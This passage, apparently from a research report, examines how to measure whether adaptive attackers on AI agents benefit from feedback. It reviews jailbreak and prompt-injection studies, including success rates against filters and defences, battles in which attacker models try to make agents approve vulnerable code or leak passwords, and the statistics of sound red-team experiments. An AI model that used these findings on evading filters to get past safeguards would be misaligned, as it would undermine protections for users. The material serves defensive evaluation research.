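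*Self-Evolving Defense* (Le, Gondi and colleagues, 2026) also tested defences against both kinds of attack. The paper's own defence turns each successful attack into a written rule that the agent consults later. The table gives attack success rates on harmful requests to the model DeepSeek V4 Flash. AutoDAN-Turbo and X-Teaming are attackers that revise their prompts after seeing the target's responses. Llama Guard 3 is a safety filter, and SafeHarbor retrieves safety rules from a fixed memory.

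| Defence | Prompts written in advance | AutoDAN-Turbo | X-Teaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.6% | 98.0% | 50.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 8.2% | 97.9% | 39.9% |
| SafeHarbor | 9.6% | 93.4% | 35.2% |
| Self-Evolving Defense | 3.1% | 17.8% | 7.8% |

AutoDAN-Turbo's success rate rises from 25.6% to 98.0% even in the top row, where there is no defence to adapt to. Much of Llama Guard 3's apparent collapse must therefore come from something other than the attacker adapting to it. The number of attempts is an obvious candidate, because AutoDAN-Turbo was allowed 50 per request. If 8.2% of attempts get past the filter and all requests are equally hard, at least one of 50 independent attempts will get past it about 99% of the time.

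The number of attempts needed fits this explanation. In a set of 100 requests, AutoDAN-Turbo's successes against the undefended model took a mean of 4.1 attempts and a median of 3. An attacker that learned nothing and had a constant 24% chance of success per attempt would produce the same mean and median. With Llama Guard 3, the mean was 5.7 and the median 4, which matches a constant chance of about 18%. This doesn't prove that the attacker learned nothing. The implied 18% is about twice the 8.2% for prompts written in advance, so AutoDAN-Turbo's prompts may have been better at getting past the filter, either because of feedback or because they were better written from the start.

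*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents RETA, a defence that trains an agent to check each action against the user's request. The study first compared existing defences on the model Qwen3-4B. Averaged across those defences, the strongest fixed attack succeeded 21.7% of the time and the strongest adaptive attack 41.8%.

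This comparison favoured the adaptive attacks in several ways. He and colleagues tested the fixed attacks on 420 ordinary cases. To save computation, they tested the adaptive attacks on only 40, chosen because simple attacks already succeeded on them when the model had no defence. Four of the six adaptive attacks could query the target 80 to 260 times per case, while the fixed attacks never queried it. Chance can also inflate the highest of several success rates, especially with 40 cases, where each success adds 2.5 percentage points.

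The average over all attacks of each kind is more informative than the maximum. The fixed column below averages five attacks and the adaptive column six:

| Defence on Qwen3-4B | Fixed attacks | Adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3% | 32.1% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 17.1% | 16.3% |
| PIGuard | 3.3% | 33.8% |
| MELON | 3.9% | 20.8% |
| MetaSecAlign | 3.5% | 12.5% |
| RETA | 2.9% | 2.9% |

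Without a defence, the adaptive attacks did no better on average than the fixed ones, despite their extra attempts and easier cases. Prompt Sandwiching roughly halved the success of both. PIGuard, a filter trained to recognise injected instructions, cut the fixed attacks' successes by about nine tenths but didn't reduce the adaptive attacks' successes. These comparisons all use the same two sets of cases, so the adaptive attacks' easier cases can't by themselves explain why PIGuard didn't work against them when Prompt Sandwiching did.

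This is better evidence than the headline figures that adaptive attacks have a particular advantage over some defences, but that advantage may not come from feedback. He and colleagues argue that such filters recognise familiar patterns, which an attacker can avoid by rewording the injection. A new wording prepared before the test might work just as well. Repeated attempts could also help, because a filter that stops most of them may still miss one in 80. A better fixed baseline would use new wordings that the same attacking model wrote without seeing the target's responses, and would allow as many attempts as the adaptive attack.

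The two prompt-injection studies also report very different attack success rates against the same defence, Prompt Sandwiching. Nasr and colleagues' search beat it more than 95% of the time. When He and colleagues limited a version of that search to 200 queries per case, it succeeded 27.5% of the time. The target models and cases may account for some of the difference, so we can't attribute all of it to the query limit.

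Le and colleagues ran a cleaner comparison on the defender's side. They let their defence learn from X-Teaming's attacks on the first 100 requests to GLM-5.2, then either froze its rules or let it keep learning from later attacks. Over the whole sequence, the attacks succeeded on 23.4% of requests without the defence, 13.4% with the frozen rules and 9.4% with continued learning. Both versions had the same rules when one was frozen and faced the same attack method, so the 4-point difference between them is a reasonable estimate of what further learning added, though it comes from a single sequence of requests.

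## How can feedback be removed while all else stays equal?

Le and colleagues isolated the value of further learning by freezing one copy of a defence, and the same approach works on an attacker. The experimenter keeps the attacking model, its goal and its budget the same, but stops the target's behaviour from affecting what the attacker does next. Any resulting drop in harm is due to the loss of feedback, provided that the experimenter removed nothing else.

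### Four ways to break the link

In the earlier notation, an adaptive attacker's next action is aₜ = π(h(t)), where the history h(t) holds its past actions and observations. Experimenters can cut the observations out of this rule in four ways:

| Control | What determines the next action | In the payment system |
|---|---|---|
| History withheld | The same rule, given an empty history | The attacker writes each of its ten alterations as if it were the first |
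| History shuffled | The same rule, given history from another task | The attacker reads the checker's refusals from a different batch of invoices |
| Frozen replay | A recorded sequence | Ten alterations that worked last week go into a new run unchanged |
| Yoking | The sequence from a paired run | Whatever the attacker does to one run also happens to a second run |

Withholding or shuffling the history keeps the attacker running but changes what it reads. Replay and yoking remove the attacker and keep only its output. They treat the target the same way, but replay studies tend to pick sequences that succeeded, while yoking pairs every adaptive run, successful or not, with a run that receives the same schedule of faults.

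### Fifteen attempts with and without a record

Jain and colleagues tested attackers with and without access to their history. In their benchmark, a battle is a series of up to 15 attempts on one defending model. The attacker normally sees its earlier attempts, the defender's replies and feedback from the scoring program. The history-free attacker saw none of these but still had 15 attempts. Attackers won 13 of 36 battles with history and 0 of 36 without it.

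The battles covered three tasks. A code reviewer must not approve a vulnerable program, an assistant that turns meeting transcripts into action items must not include a certain account number, and a coding assistant must not reveal a previous user's password. Each combination of task, attacker and defender had three battles per arm:

| Attacker and defender | Code review | Meeting notes | Password | All three, without history |
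|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 against GPT-5.4 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 against itself | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 9 |
| GPT-5.4 against Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 9 |
| GPT-5.4 against itself | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 9 |

History helped Claude Opus 4.6 far more than it helped GPT-5.4. Claude Opus 4.6 won 11 of its 18 battles with history, and GPT-5.4 won 2 of 18.

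This experiment tests whether luck over 15 attempts could explain the rise in success after the first round, which the benchmark's main results left open. If luck were enough, the attackers without history would have won about as often as those with it. They won 0 of 36 times, which is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 10%, well below the 36% for attackers with history, so repetition can't be the main explanation on these three tasks.

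The randomisation was incomplete because the launch script shuffled eight jobs, one for each combination of attacker, defender and arm, rather than individual battles. The nine battles in each job ran together, so a temporary change in a commercial model could have affected all nine. One such change would not explain the results, because three of the four jobs with history contained wins and none of the four without history did.

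Two of the code-review wins are also doubtful. The attacker had submitted a repaired version of the program, so the reviewer was arguably right to approve it. Without those two, the score is 11 of 36 against 0 of 36.

The size of the effect doesn't generalize to the rest of the benchmark. Across all 21 tasks, attackers with history won 11.4% of battles, so the average adaptation effect is at most 11.4 percentage points, even if attackers without history never won. Jain and colleagues had also revised their tasks during development so that successful attacks could emerge over several rounds, which favours attackers that can use what happened in earlier rounds.

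### What disappears along with the feedback

A history-free attacker loses its memory of its own attempts as well as the target's replies. A language model that receives the same prompt 15 times may write much the same attack each time, but if it can read its earlier attempts, it can avoid repeating them without any information from the target. Some of the 36-point difference may therefore come from variety rather than feedback. An arm in which the attacker sees its own attempts, but no replies or scores, would separate the two effects, but Jain and colleagues did not run one.

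The attacker's instructions can also distort the comparison, as another of their experiments shows. All the attackers in it had history. Jain and colleagues varied whether the defender remembered earlier attempts, and whether the attacker's instructions assumed a series of new sessions or one continuing conversation. Claude Opus 4.6 attacked three defending models in 54 battles per arm:

| Attacker's instructions assume | Defender starts afresh | Defender remembers |
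|---|---|---|
| New sessions | 31 of 54 (57.4%) | 17 of 54 (31.5%) |
| One continuing conversation | 2 of 54 (3.7%) | 8 of 54 (14.8%) |

With the new-session instructions, a defender with memory lost 17 battles instead of 31. Nearly all of this reduction came from the meeting notes task, where the attacker's wins fell from 13 of 18 to 1. Its wins fell from 13 to 11 on the password task and stayed at 5 on a task about judging a submitted paper.

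Changing the attacker's instructions made an even larger difference. Against a defender that started afresh, the continuing-conversation instructions cut the attacker's wins from 31 to 2. Those instructions described this defender wrongly, but that can't fully explain the drop, because the attacker also did worse with them against the defender with memory, which they described correctly.

An experimenter who hides earlier attempts from the attacker will often have to edit its instructions too, since telling it to learn from those attempts would no longer make sense. The edit alone might change the success rate. One check is to give the edited instructions to an attacker that can still see its earlier attempts.

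The experimenter should treat the target's memory the same way in both arms. In the payment system, the checker may become stricter after each altered payment it refuses. If the experimenter resets the checker between alterations only in the history-free arm, the arms will differ in the information available to the checker as well as to the attacker.

### A trained attacker that kept most of its success

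A much larger experiment found a smaller effect. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *CoER*, trained an attacker and a tool-using agent against each other, then tested how much the attacker relied on feedback. The target in this test was an agent built on the model Qwen3.5-9B, before any training against attacks. During a single run, the attacker could place up to three injections in the data that tools returned to the agent. It normally saw its earlier injections, a trace of the agent's visible actions and a notice that it had not yet reached its goal. Each arm covered the same 1,187 cases:

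| What the attacker could see | Successful attacks | Success rate | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 460 | 38.75% | |
| Everything except the agent's latest behaviour | 437 | 36.82% | 1.94 |
| History from other tasks instead of its own | 427 | 35.97% | 2.78 |
| Everything except its own earlier injections | 425 | 35.80% | 2.95 |
| No history and no trace | 351 | 29.57% | 9.18 |

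Without any feedback, the attacker still kept about three quarters of its success rate. Learning from responses probably accounts for only part of the 9.18-point drop, because the last arm also removes the user's task and the agent's recent steps. These are in the trace, and the attacker normally reads them before its first injection, when there is no response to learn from. In a separate test with the trace, a single injection succeeded in 28.56% of cases, almost as often as three injections without trace or history. We don't know how often a single injection would succeed without the trace, so we can't tell how much of the drop comes from losing this context and how much from losing the responses.

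The arm that hides the agent's latest behaviour comes closer to isolating feedback, and the loss in that arm is only 1.94 points. But some feedback remained, because the experimenters stopped injections once an attack succeeded. A request for another injection therefore implied that the last one had failed.

The loss from hiding earlier injections is hard to interpret for a different reason. The published rates imply that about 1,095 cases in this arm reached an injection point, compared with about 1,150 in the full arm. The attacker's memory can't affect whether a run reaches its first injection point, so this shortfall must come from chance or from how the experiment ran. Among the cases that reached an injection point, the loss was only 1.2 points.

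The result with shuffled history is the most informative. Attackers that read history from other tasks succeeded in 76 more cases than attackers with no history or trace, which recovers 70% of the gap between no feedback and full feedback. History from another task can't tell the attacker how the agent has just reacted, but there are other possible reasons for the extra successes:

- The attacker had always received a history during training, so it may write worse injections when the history is missing.
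- Other tasks involved the same agent, so their history may reveal its general habits.
- Zhang and colleagues describe this arm as replacing the history, so the attacker may still have had the trace of the current run.

If an attacker writes better only because a history is present, the improvement involves no learning from the target, and knowledge of the agent's general habits doesn't come from the current run. But a trace of the current run would show the attacker how the agent had just reacted, so this arm may not have removed all feedback.

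Chance could explain the differences of two or three points. Two runs of the full arm with identical settings gave 38.75% and 39.26%, and each arm ran with a single random seed. The 9-point difference is too large to be explained by chance. For this attacker, the adaptation effect is between roughly zero and 9 points, depending mostly on which arm counts as the attacker without feedback.

The traces contain cases where the attacker reacts to the agent. In one shopping run, the agent ignored the first injection and decided to search more widely, and the next injection built on that decision. But only a comparison between arms can show whether reacting makes the attacker more successful.

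### Why one attacker collapsed and the other did not

The most likely explanation is that the attackers knew different amounts before the test. Feedback helps an attacker less when it already knows its target well. In Jain and colleagues' main experiment, the first attempt succeeded in 3 of 945 battles, or 0.3%. Zhang and colleagues' attacker succeeded 28.56% of the time with a single injection. This attacker had practised against agents built on the same model, and its instructions named the exact action to trigger and listed kinds of injection that had worked before. Feedback from practice had already shaped its weights, and withholding its history during the test doesn't undo that training.

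The effect of removing feedback also depends on the number of attempts. Feedback on one injection can only improve later ones, and raising the limit from one injection to three added 10.7 points to the trained attacker's success. Learning from responses therefore can't have contributed much more than that, unless later injections written without feedback would have hurt the attack, for instance by making the agent suspicious. An attacker with 15 attempts has more time to learn and more to gain from it.

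The studies also used different targets, tasks and memory rules, and nobody has varied these one at a time. Researchers could test the prior-knowledge explanation directly by withholding history from the same attacker before and after training. If the explanation is right, the attacker should lose a larger share of its success before training than after.

Such a test should also include an attacker trained without history from the start. An attacker that learned to rely on history may do badly when it is removed. Removing it therefore shows how much that attacker depends on history, but not how well an attacker designed to work without feedback would do.

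Both studies tested attacks on single agents. In a system such as the payment example, an attacker might see messages from several agents. The experimenter would have to withhold all of them, because a later message from a worker that mentioned the checker's refusal would restore the feedback.

### Replaying an attack that worked

Jain and colleagues also froze 62 attack sequences that had won battles and replayed each one three times against each of three models:

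| Model the sequence had beaten | Replayed on Claude Opus 4.6 | Replayed on GPT-5.4 | Replayed on Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 of 36 | 5 of 36 | 3 of 36 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1 of 36 | 25 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3 of 114 | 6 of 114 | 84 of 114 |

Replays on the original target succeeded in 125 of 186 trials (67.2%), and replays on other targets succeeded in 44 of 372 (11.8%). Of those 44 successes, 26 came from a single pairing, in which sequences that had succeeded against GPT-5.4 were replayed on Gemini. In the other five pairings, only 18 of 336 replays succeeded.

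A recorded sequence already contains what the attacker learned while producing it, so the attacker may have needed feedback even though two thirds of the replays on the original target worked without any. In the earlier network example, an attacker with no map always found the critical node when it had feedback, but only 7% of the time when it didn't. Replaying the successful removal on the same network works every time. Replay measures whether the attacker needs feedback to carry out an attack it has already found, while a history-free arm measures whether it needs feedback to find one.

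The 67.2% also can't be used as the value for harm without feedback in the formula for the adaptation effect, because Jain and colleagues replayed only sequences that had already succeeded. The original success rate in this group was therefore 100% by selection. About a third of the replays failed against the same target, which shows that luck played some part in the original successes.

The low success on other models could arise because attackers tailored their sequences to the replies they saw, or simply because each model has its own weaknesses. In a larger set of battles on the password task, attackers beat Claude Opus 4.6 in 30 of 60, GPT-5.4 in 6 of 60 and Gemini in 3 of 60. So a sequence aimed at the password could fail on GPT-5.4 and Gemini even if the attacker had written it without feedback.

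Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026), in *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*, asked how much of a successful sequence is still needed once the attacker has found it. They studied jailbreaks that unfold over a conversation of up to five turns. They deleted the attacker's earliest messages and sent the rest, unchanged, in a new conversation where the target wrote new replies. If v is the original attack score, vₖ the score from replaying only the last k messages, and ε a small tolerance, the "effective horizon" is

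H = the smallest k for which vₖ ≥ v − ε

On average, about half of the messages were enough to recover the same progress. In 111 successful five-turn attacks, the average was 51%, or between two and three messages. More than half of the successful two-turn attacks worked with the final message alone.

This measure favors short sequences, because one that works only 30% of the time still counts as enough if it happens to work when replayed. In a five-turn attack, this can happen at several lengths. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that repeated replays would give more robust estimates.

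They also stress that recovering an attack is different from discovering it, and one of their training experiments modestly supports this distinction. The training method they started from rewards every message in a successful attack equally. When they removed this reward from messages before the effective horizon, the attacker's success fell in four of nine combinations of target and benchmark. When they reduced the reward instead, success rose in all nine, by 6.9 points on average. The four drops suggest that the early messages contributed something, since removing their reward should otherwise have done no damage.

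More history can make an attack less successful. Wei and colleagues continued failed attacks from their most successful point. With one attack method, keeping the full conversation up to that point raised success by 10.5 points on average, while keeping only the messages needed to reach that point again raised it by 17.4. The budgets were not equal, because finding the shorter sequence took extra replays. Deleting early messages also removes them from the target's context, so the gain may have come because the target had less reason to refuse, not because the attacker had better information.

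### Church's objection to yoked controls

Yoking comes from the psychology of learning. *Bias in Avoidance-Yoked Eyelid Conditioning Comparisons* (Cormier, 1974) describes a 1961 experiment by Moore and Gormezano in which people could avoid a puff of air to the eye by blinking in time. Each person had a partner who received a puff on the same trials, whether or not the partner blinked. The two groups therefore got the same number and pattern of puffs, and differed only in whether blinking could prevent them. The people who could avoid the puff blinked more, apparently because they had control over it.

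In 1964 Church argued that such results are ambiguous, because individuals differ in how strongly the puffs affect them. A quick learner soon starts to avoid the puffs while a slow learner goes on receiving them, so each person who can avoid the puff gets a number suited to their own rate of learning. In the yoked group, a slow learner with a quick partner gets too few puffs to learn. A quick learner with a slow partner gets more than necessary, but the extra puffs add too little learning to make up for the slow learners' shortfall. The yoked group therefore blinks less on average, even if having control makes no difference.

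Choosing at random which member of a pair is yoked doesn't remove this bias. Randomisation makes the groups similar on average, but each schedule still suits the individual who produced it, and suits the partner only by chance. Cormier tested Church's argument in three experiments with 228 rabbits, using several designs meant to reduce or expose the mismatch. Cormier concluded that bias explained the difference between avoidance and yoked animals in this procedure, and might explain similar differences elsewhere.

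The same bias can appear in red-teaming when an attacker stops as soon as it succeeds. Suppose an attacker makes up to ten alterations to the payment system, always in the same order, and uses feedback only to decide when to stop. In half of the runs the first alteration causes an unauthorised payment, and in the other half it takes five, so every attacked run ends in harm. Each yoked run is then paired at random with an attacked run and receives the same number of alterations. A quarter of the yoked runs need five alterations but receive one, so harm falls to 75%. The 25-point difference comes entirely from the stopping rule, though it could be mistaken for skilful adaptation. Making the attacker use all ten alterations in every run, even after success, would remove the difference.

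### When the schedule meets a different run

The result of a yoked comparison also depends on which runs the experimenter pairs. If the two runs involve different invoices, an alteration that names one supplier may make no sense in a run that doesn't include that supplier. The yoked run then suffers less harm because the attack doesn't fit the task, and the attacker could have known the task before the run began, without any feedback.

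Pairing two runs of the same task avoids that problem but creates another. *Effects of adaptive scaffolding on performance, cognitive load and engagement*, a randomised trial of a learning game, compares students who receive help tailored to their needs with partners who receive the same help whatever their own needs. If both students happen to have the same needs, the partner's help is well tailored too. In a software test, if the payment system behaved identically every time, the yoked run would be an exact copy of the original and cause the same harm. The comparison would then show no effect of feedback, even if the attacker had relied on feedback for every choice.

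Systems built on language models vary between runs, so the yoked run never copies the original exactly. The first alteration may lead the checker to refuse a payment in the original run but release it in the yoked run. The attacker's later alterations then respond to events that never happened in the yoked run. Identifying messages by sender and content, as in a fixed strategy designed in advance, keeps the alterations aimed at the right messages, but an alteration written in response to a refusal still won't fit a run without one.

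Matching the schedule of events is not enough, because the events may still relate differently to behaviour, as a dispute about pigeons shows. In some experiments, pigeons get food only if they vary their sequence of pecks, while yoked pigeons get food at the same times whatever they do. *A Critical Review of the Support for Variability as an Operant Dimension* accepts that yoking controls for the food being intermittent and delayed. But the yoked birds never experience the consistent loss of food for a particular response, and such losses are known to make behaviour more variable.

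In the payment system, yoking matches the number of alterations scheduled, but not necessarily the number that take effect. If ten take effect in the original runs and seven in the yoked runs, part of the difference in harm comes from the number of failures. Trace records would show the mismatch, and a curve of harm against budget would show roughly how much three fewer alterations change the harm.

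The designs that Cormier used have counterparts for AI agents, some of them easier to apply than with animals:

- Matching: estimate beforehand how easily each task fails, and pair tasks that fail at similar rates.
- Multiple yoking: send each schedule to several runs, so that one unusual run has little influence.
- Reciprocal yoking: let each of two tasks supply a schedule for the other.
- Self-yoking: send the schedule to a new run of the task that produced it. An animal remembers its earlier training, but an experimenter can restart a software system from the same state.

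Self-yoking and a history-free arm are most useful together because they detect different uses of feedback. Self-yoking measures how much the attacker gains by reacting to events in a particular run. Withholding history also removes what the attacker learns about the system's consistent behavior, such as which wording the checker always rejects. If harm stays high under self-yoking but falls sharply when the attacker has no history, feedback mattered mainly for finding the attack, and replaying a recording of that attack is almost as dangerous as running the attacker that produced it.

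## How should the experiment be randomised, sized and analysed?

The random-fault baseline, the fixed strategy and the history-free attacker each rule out a different explanation for the harm, so an experiment to measure the adaptation effect should run all three on the same tasks as the adaptive attacker. The payment system is again the example, and all its figures are invented.

### Five arms on the same invoices

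Each task is one batch of ten invoices. In each attacked run of the main comparison, an attacker can alter up to 20 messages, twice the earlier limit, so that the adaptive attacker has more responses to learn from.

| Arm | What happens to the messages | What it adds to the arm above |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | They pass through the interceptor unchanged | |
| Random faults | 20 random alterations | Disturbance |
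| Best fixed strategy | 20 alterations settled before the run | A goal and a plan |
| History-free attacker | 20 alterations written during the run, each without any record of the others | A model that writes for the message in front of it |
| Adaptive attacker | 20 alterations by the same model, with its record | Feedback |

The difference between the last two arms estimates the adaptation effect. A sixth arm, in which the attacker sees its own attempts but not the responses, would separate the effect of feedback from the effect of memory.

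The experimenter may also want to know whether the effect depends on the workflow layout or the budget. In the parallel layout used so far, the three workers examine each invoice separately. In a sequential layout, each worker sees the previous worker's proposal first. Testing the four attacked arms in both layouts, with budgets of ten and 20 alterations, gives 16 combinations, and a clean arm for each layout brings the total to 18. Running all 18 equally often would be wasteful, so this plan gives 450 runs to each of the four attacked arms in the parallel layout with 20 alterations, 450 to that layout's clean arm, and 150 to each of the other 13 combinations, or 4,200 in total.

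Some batches, and some of the language models that run the agents, are easier to attack than others. Blocking keeps these differences out of the comparison between arms. A block is one batch on one model, run once in every arm. With three models, the experimenter randomly assigns 150 of the 450 batches to each. Within a block, the experimenter runs the arms in random order and restores the system to the same starting state before each run. Because the order is random, a provider's change to a commercial model partway through is equally likely to affect any arm.

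Blocking also makes the estimate more precise. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the variance of a difference between two arms that share n tasks:

Var(difference) = [Var(A) + Var(N) − 2 Cov(A, N)] / n

When both attackers tend to succeed on the same batches, the covariance is positive, and subtracting it narrows the interval around the adaptation effect without requiring more test runs.

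### What counts as one observation

The sample size in the formula is the number of independent observations, which may be very small even when there are many runs. Biologists count experimental units, which Lazic, Clarke-Williams and Munafò (2018), in *What exactly is 'N' in cell culture and animal experiments?*, define as whatever the researcher assigns to a condition randomly and independently. Weighing the brains of one male and one female mouse five times each produces ten measurements but can't show that males have heavier brains, because there is only one animal of each sex. Lazic and colleagues found that only 22% of 200 animal studies replicated the right unit, while 46% inflated their sample size by counting the wrong one.

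They also require that units do not influence one another. Runs of the adaptive attacker meet this condition if the experimenter erases its memory after each run. If the attacker carries lessons from one run to the next, later outcomes depend on earlier ones, and the unit is the whole campaign, meaning the series of runs that share one memory. A campaign of 450 runs is then a single observation. The attacker may have found a weakness early by luck, and a second campaign might never find it.

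Medical researchers face the same problem when they randomise clinics instead of patients. *Power and sample size for cluster randomized and stepped wedge trials* (2020) describes the usual adjustment, which multiplies the required sample by a design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of runs in a campaign and ρ is the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in outcomes that lies between campaigns. With 45 runs per campaign and ρ = 0.05, the design effect is 3.2. Ten such campaigns contain 450 runs but provide only about as much information as 141 independent runs.

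Repeated runs of the same batch are useful, but they are not independent observations either. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents ten times on each of 500 tasks. The best and worst of the ten overall scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the configuration. Setting the model's sampling randomness to zero did not remove the variation.

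How should an experimenter divide a fixed number of runs between new batches and repeats? With K repeats of each batch in each arm, the variance in Miller's framework becomes

Var(difference) = [ω² + (σ_A² + σ_N²)/K] / n

where ω² is how much the true effect varies between batches, and σ_A² and σ_N² are the variation between repeats in the two arms. If nK is fixed, more batches reduce the first term and leave the second unchanged. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, reach the same conclusion for a single average score. In their example, 400 runs spread over 100 tasks give a 68% smaller standard error than 400 runs on ten tasks. Repeats make sense once the experimenter runs out of batches.

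The analysis has to treat repeats, or batches from the same supplier, as a cluster. Miller found that on one reading benchmark with many questions about each passage, the correct standard error was about three times the one calculated as if every question were independent.

### How many runs are enough

Let p_N and p_A be the expected rates of harm under the history-free and adaptive attackers, and δ the difference between them. The number of independent runs needed in each arm is

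n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p_N(1 − p_N) + p_A(1 − p_A)] / δ²

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, so the test wrongly finds a difference in 5% of experiments where none exists. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, so the test detects a true difference of δ in 80% of experiments.

Suppose pilot runs suggest that the history-free attacker causes harm 30% of the time, and the company would change its defences if feedback raised this to 39%. Then

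n = 7.85 × (0.210 + 0.238) / 0.0081 ≈ 434

Other versions of the formula, with small corrections, give results up to about 460. The plan's 450 runs per arm are in the middle of this range. The number depends heavily on the size of the gap:

| Rates to tell apart | Independent runs per arm |
|---|---|
| 30% and 35% | About 1,370 |
| 30% and 39% | About 434 |
| 30% and 45% | About 160 |
| 15% and 25% | About 250 |

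The history comparison described earlier had 36 runs per arm. A study of that size can reliably detect a rise from 30% only if the rise is at least about 31 percentage points. Small studies can therefore establish very large adaptation effects but can't rule out moderate ones.

Blocking could reduce the number of runs needed. If the correlation between the two attackers' outcomes on the same batch were 0.3, about 300 batches would be enough. Experimenters rarely know this correlation in advance, so the larger number calculated without blocking is safer. Learning across runs increases the number needed. With the design effect of 3.2, each arm needs about 1,390 runs in 31 separate campaigns.

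Showing that adaptation matters more in one layout than in the other takes even more runs, because it means comparing two differences, each with its own error. Detecting a 9-point gap between the adaptation effects in two layouts takes about 870 runs in each of four arms. The plan's smaller arms have only 150 runs each, so each adaptation effect would have a margin of error of about 11 points. That is too imprecise to support such a claim, so these results would be useful only for choosing what to test next.

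### Fixing the plan before the first run

Before starting, the experimenter should write down the main comparison, the definition of harm, the number of runs and how crashed runs will be treated. An experiment with two layouts, two budgets and three models has 12 possible adaptation effects. If none is real and the tests are independent, there is a 46% chance that at least one will be statistically significant at the 5% level.

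Choosing the most promising comparison after seeing the data also exaggerates the measured effect, as choosing the best of 20 fixed strategies did. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) tested whether training a model on harmful advice made it more self-interested. In a preliminary run covering seven traits, self-interest was one of the two with the clearest shifts, at about 18 points. Kaplan then wrote new questions for that trait, fixed the analysis in advance, and measured a shift of 12 points. Chance may explain part of the drop, because the preliminary estimate was imprecise.

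Checking the results during the experiment creates a similar problem. If there is no effect, an experimenter who tests at the 5% level after each fifth of the runs, and stops at the first significant result, will still report an effect about 14% of the time. Some tests allow continuous checking. *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* (2026), which tests whether models understand price charts, includes one that works like a series of bets against the claim of no effect. The running score starts at 1 and doesn't grow on average if the claim is true. The chance that it ever reaches 20 is then at most 5%, so the experimenter can stop and report an effect if it does, or stop whenever the budget runs out.

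Such tests can save many runs when the effect is large, but their validity still depends on how the runs were collected. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), which presents a different stopping method, warns that the decision to stop may be invalid if tasks are chosen in response to earlier results or the model changes during the evaluation. Its method also needs the tasks to be shuffled, which the evaluation software it works with doesn't do by default. In the payment experiment, the experimenter should stop only after a complete block, so that every arm has covered the same batches.

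### How a judge's errors create a false effect

Many kinds of harm are harder to recognise than an unauthorised payment. Suppose harm meant that a worker had disclosed a supplier's confidential terms, and a language model acting as judge read the record of each run to decide whether this had happened. Let α be the true share of harmful runs. The judge's true positive rate, TPR, is the share of harmful runs that it marks as harmful. Its false positive rate, FPR, is the share of harmless runs that it marks as harmful. Harmful runs then add TPR × α to the measured rate and harmless runs add FPR × (1 − α), so

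expected rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

If the judge has the same error rates in both arms, subtracting one arm from the other gives

measured difference = (TPR − FPR) × (α_A − α_N)

Error rates that are equal across conditions therefore shrink the measured adaptation effect but do not create a false one. With a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%, a true effect of 9 percentage points would appear as about 7.7.

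Unequal errors are more dangerous. In this example, feedback makes no difference to the true rate of harm, but the judge raises more false alarms in the adaptive arm:

| | History-free attacker | Adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|
| True rate of harm | 30% | 30% |
| True positive rate | 90% | 90% |
| False positive rate | 5% | 18% |
| Expected measured rate | 30.5% | 39.6% |

The judge's errors alone have created an adaptation effect of 9 points, and more runs would only make it look more certain. Such errors can create a false difference even when the judge's overall accuracy is the same for both systems. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both have a true success rate of 50% and the judge is 80% accurate on each, but the expected measured rates are 46% and 60%. The judge has a TPR of 76% and an FPR of 16% on the first system, and a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 30%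 on the second.

False alarms are likely to be more common in the adaptive arm because its runs may contain longer and more suspicious exchanges. An attacker that sees the judge's verdicts can also learn what the judge mistakes for success. The attacker should therefore get feedback only from the payment system, and the judge that scores the final results should have no part in the attack.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) provides evidence of such differences. It compared automated judges' verdicts with 6,642 human labels of responses to attacks on single models, and found that the judges' accuracy depended on the combination of attack and target. In one comparison, an attack that tries many random variations of a request had the highest success rate before correction for false positives and the lowest afterwards. The paper's conclusion that judges perform little better than chance overstates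 the problem for ordinary use, because humans labelled only responses that another judge had already marked as harmful. This left out the many obvious refusals that judges get right.

An experimenter who knows the error rates can reverse the formula:

α = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows how to estimate the error rates from a sample of human-labelled cases and include the uncertainty of those estimates in the final interval. For the adaptive arm above, the correction gives (39.6 − 18) / (90 − 18) = 30%, which is the true rate. But if the experimenter uses the history-free arm's error rates for both arms to save effort, the adaptive arm's result becomes (39.6 − 5) / (90 − 5) = 40.7%. The correction then enlarges the false effect from 9.1 to 10.7 points.

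*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports an even worse error with real data. When two models answered biology questions, applying the same correction to both confidently favoured the less accurate model. Fiedler recommends estimating TPR − FPR separately for each side of a comparison before trusting any correction. That takes a lot of labelling. Even with 100 harmful and 100 harmless labelled runs from the adaptive arm, that arm's corrected rate would have a margin of error of about 10 points, compared with about 4 for a perfect judge.

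The judge should also not know which arm a run came from. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) found that labels describing a text's source changed language models' verdicts, but the models' explanations almost never mentioned the labels. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that judges scored work higher when it was labelled as their own and lower when it was labelled as another's, regardless of who had produced it. The experimenter should therefore remove arm names, file names and the attacker's private reasoning from the record, rather than rely on the judge's explanations to reveal bias.

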